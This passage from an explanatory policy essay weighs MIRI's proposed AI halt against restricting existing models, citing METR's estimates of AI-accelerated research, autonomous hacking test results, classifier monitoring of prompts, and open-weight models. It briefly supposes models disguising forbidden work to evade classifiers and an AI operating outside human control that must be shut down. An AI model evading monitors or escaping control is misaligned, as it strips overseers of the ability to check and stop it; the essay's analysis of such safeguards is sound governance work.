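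However, the exemption is narrower than its defenders imply. "Safety evaluations" means testing models, and the draft does not list alignment research among its examples. An exemption from the compute limits in Article IV would also leave the research restrictions in Article VIII in place. A better way of training a model to follow instructions could easily make it more capable too, and the agency would then have to either ban the work or allow it under supervision. MIRI could answer much of the objection by naming alignment research in both articles.

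The underlying disagreement is about whether a model can be useful enough for the hardest safety research and still be controllable. Plan A's supporters think this is plausible, even for models somewhat beyond human ability in particular fields. MIRI's team expects that early human-level systems may not solve the hardest safety problems quickly, and that more capable ones would be too risky to build. Experiments on existing models cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about models that nobody has trained yet.

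Plan A would also create a risk by requiring all research to be published, because anyone with sixteen H100s and a downloaded model could try the new techniques. A commenter on *AI 2040* points out that this rule assumes nobody could use them to make existing open-weight models dangerous. MIRI's draft is designed to avoid this risk through research restrictions that would keep such techniques from being developed or shared.

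## The case for restricting the use of existing models as well

MIRI's case for leaving existing models in use holds only while none of them can cause catastrophic harm through inference or automate much of AI development. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt to begin before anyone had trained such a model, because inspectors can detect the training of a new model much more easily than dangerous research by an old one. They expected checks on use to become more expensive, and perhaps impossible, as models improved. They thought their draft would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, but might not be if governments waited. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, when the team judged that running them did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer.

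### How much AI speeds up AI research

The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes Claude, studying how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

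The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. METR estimates that this number has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure for all developers combined is 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

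METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI would account for about two-fifths of its current progress. That share is hard to reconcile with MIRI's judgement of August 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted material could support several interpretations.

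Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. A halt would prevent those future models, so the filing is weaker evidence for restricting existing ones.

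Research can also speed up without creating immediate danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, though it thought they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

Much of the speed-up might disappear under a halt, because Anthropic's models work alongside expert staff who can run very large experiments, and a halt would forbid most of those. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that it is not publicly known how much AI research depends on such experiments. However, small experiments can be enough to develop a new idea. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Eight H100s is half the size of the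 largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, so an existing model could keep searching for better methods without inspectors seeing it.

Some of the most important models may also be unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could suggest steady progress with one jump, when Claude Mythos appeared. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. A halt that limited only what companies sell would still let them use unreleased models for their own research.

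### Hacking without human help

The other half of MIRI's condition concerns catastrophic harm, and some striking recent evidence is about cyberattacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed.

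Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. It said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability.

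The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder within fifteen hours.

Breaking into one company's network is also far short of a catastrophe. But at $168 a run, ten thousand attempts would cost about $1.7 million, which many governments and criminal groups could afford. A model's safeguards would not protect anyone if a thief copied its parameters and trained the safeguards away. The evidence that existing models meet MIRI's condition is therefore stronger for AI research than for catastrophic harm, though the cyber results have changed so quickly that a judgement from 2025 is unreliable.

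It would be hard to write a rule that took effect automatically once models became capable enough. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Acting only after serious harm

Governments might not agree to a halt until AI had already done substantial damage. Barnett and colleagues plan for this case in their "Last-minute Wake-up". Authorities would first deal with the emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips. Depending on how good the monitoring was, they might switch the chips off or allow only workloads they could verify. Strict limits on training would still be the most important measure, but authorities might also have to restrict the post-training and use of existing models.

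Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt home computers, but they don't think this would be possible if sufficiently advanced models had already spread, or if better algorithms had made dangerous work possible on ordinary hardware.

In an appendix, Barnett and colleagues consider emergencies such as an AI system operating out of human control or a criminal using one for a large cyberattack. Authorities would find the hardware running the system and shut it down. Cloud providers and online banks could check their customers' identities to keep the system from renting more computers or collecting money, and power grids and stock markets could have circuit breakers to stop failures from spreading. Shutting the system down would be fairly simple if it were confined to data centres. If it had spread to personal computers, Barnett and colleagues are not sure anyone could do it, and they suggest researching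 options such as cutting off parts of the electricity grid. This is an argument for controlling who can obtain a dangerous model before an emergency, when the measures are much less drastic.

### Kinds of limit

A government could withdraw a model altogether, restrict who may use it, forbid particular uses, or cap the computing power that runs it.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The episode shows that a government can quickly take a model out of service when one company runs it on servers the government can reach. It provides little evidence about whether rival states could enforce the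 same rule on each other. To stop automated AI research, such an order would also have to cover the company's own staff.

Restricting access to a model is milder than withdrawing it from everybody. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. If a model is good at hacking, the people who defend hospitals, banks and power grids could get it first and use it to find weaknesses they need to fix. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI can attack critical systems before anyone has used AI to secure them. Giving defenders early access could shorten that period, while withdrawing the model would prevent them from using it too.

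In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and companies could resume automated research after the wait. A halt would need the same restriction without an end date. Still, the proposal covers companies' internal use of their models, which rules about customer use would miss.

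Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model is a limit on speed. To see how much automated research it would permit, suppose a company ran ten thousand copies of a model with 100 billion parameters, each producing 50 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes:

10⁴ × 50 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

This is a thousandth of the cap. It equals the rated speed of 100 H100s, though it might take 1,000 in practice because chips usually generate text at a small fraction of their rated speed. The cap might constrain a system that needed enormous computation to run, but it would hardly affect a large team of automated AI researchers built from today's models. A cap low enough to stop such a team would also shut down most popular AI services, which run far more copies of their models.

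Restricting particular uses fits MIRI's condition better than a speed limit does, and the public would lose less than if the models were withdrawn. But somebody would have to check what the models were doing.

### Monitoring what people ask models to do

Many AI companies already monitor use for some purposes, such as catching people who seek help with biological weapons. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that scans prompts and answers and flags forbidden content. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists classifiers as one way to check compliance with a treaty.

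Scher, a member of the MIRI team, gives this kind of monitoring a larger role than the 2025 draft did. Seven months after the draft appeared, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. If a chip runs a model capable of banned research, Scher thinks it is necessary to ensure that nobody is using the model for that research. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could still offer their existing models to the public.

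Scher thinks adding AI research to the list of forbidden uses would be a small step for these companies. Proving to foreign inspectors that the monitoring covers everything would be much harder. Users, or the models themselves, might disguise forbidden work to get it past the classifier. Inspectors would also need nearly all the relevant chips to be monitored, because running a model takes so few of them.

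Another option is to let monitored chips run only approved models. Scher prefers a list of permitted models to a list of banned ones, since evaluators cannot reliably show that an unlisted model is harmless. Developers could try to qualify a model by removing its knowledge of AI research or training it to refuse such work, but these methods are not yet robust. The chips would also have to prove which model they were running. The closest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which Scher notes has a poor record.

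### Lost benefits, privacy and false alarms

OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. A treaty that withdrew the best models would take away something many of these people use for work, study or medical questions, and would probably lose much of its public support. A ban on AI research would directly affect very few of them.

However, nearly everyone would be subject to the monitoring. Classifiers would have to scan all prompts and answers, including those about illnesses, legal disputes and politics. Scher accepts that governments could misuse such a system for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Classifiers could reduce the intrusion by reporting only suspected violations, with human reviewers involved only when necessary. This would help if people trusted whoever decided what the classifiers flag. Under MIRI's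 draft, the final decision would belong to a body in which Washington and Beijing each have a veto, so many users would have good reason to object.

Even an accurate classifier would make many mistakes at this scale. If 1.2 billion people each sent ten messages a week and the classifier wrongly flagged one in 100,000, reviewers would face 120,000 false alarms every week. Telling banned research from ordinary programming would also be hard in principle. A programmer who asks for help training a neural network faster could be building a tool to read X-rays, which MIRI wants to allow, or a better general-purpose model. Scher does not try to define which research to ban.

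Authorities could reduce false alarms by looking at whole accounts instead of single messages. A student who asks one suspicious question matters much less than a customer who runs thousands of copies of a model for months on machine learning problems. The companies with the strongest models would deserve the closest attention, and Scher suggests automated review of their code and research documents as well. These checks would catch large programmes more reliably than small ones.

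### Models that anyone can download

Limits on use work best for models that companies keep on their own servers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best public closed models. Critics can argue that if the gap is that small, restricting the closed models would inconvenience honest users and achieve little, since anyone else could download an open-weight model that is nearly as good.

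The gap is larger for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) would put October's best open models about level with the best closed models of March or April, around when Mythos Preview first completed the institute's easier test. If developers kept releasing models at the present rate, an open model might match GPT-6.2 Astra's result on Zero Energy around mid-2027.

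A halt on training would change this, because the developers of open models would have to stop as well. The gap between open and hosted models could then last for years, and while it lasted, limits on hosted models would keep the most dangerous abilities out of general circulation. Better setups and small-scale fine-tuning might close part of the gap. The availability of open weights is therefore a much stronger argument against restricting use without a halt than against restricting it as part of one. It is also a reason to start the halt early, since every strong open model that a developer releases beforehand remains available afterwards.

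Governments could extend some limits to open-weight models too. MIRI's draft would move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, where a list of approved models would prevent anyone from openly running a dangerous downloaded model on a large scale. Small clusters would still escape this monitoring. At a tenth of their rated speed, sixteen unmonitored H100s could run about 160 copies of a 100-billion-parameter model, each producing 50 tokens a second. That is a small research team by an AI company's standards, but the copies could work day and night, and a determined group could own several such clusters.

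Theft could spread the closed models as well. Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a ban on research. Until now, a secret project has needed skilled researchers as well as chips, and intelligence agencies can watch those researchers, some of whom might become whistleblowers. A project with a stolen model that could do the research itself would need only the chips.
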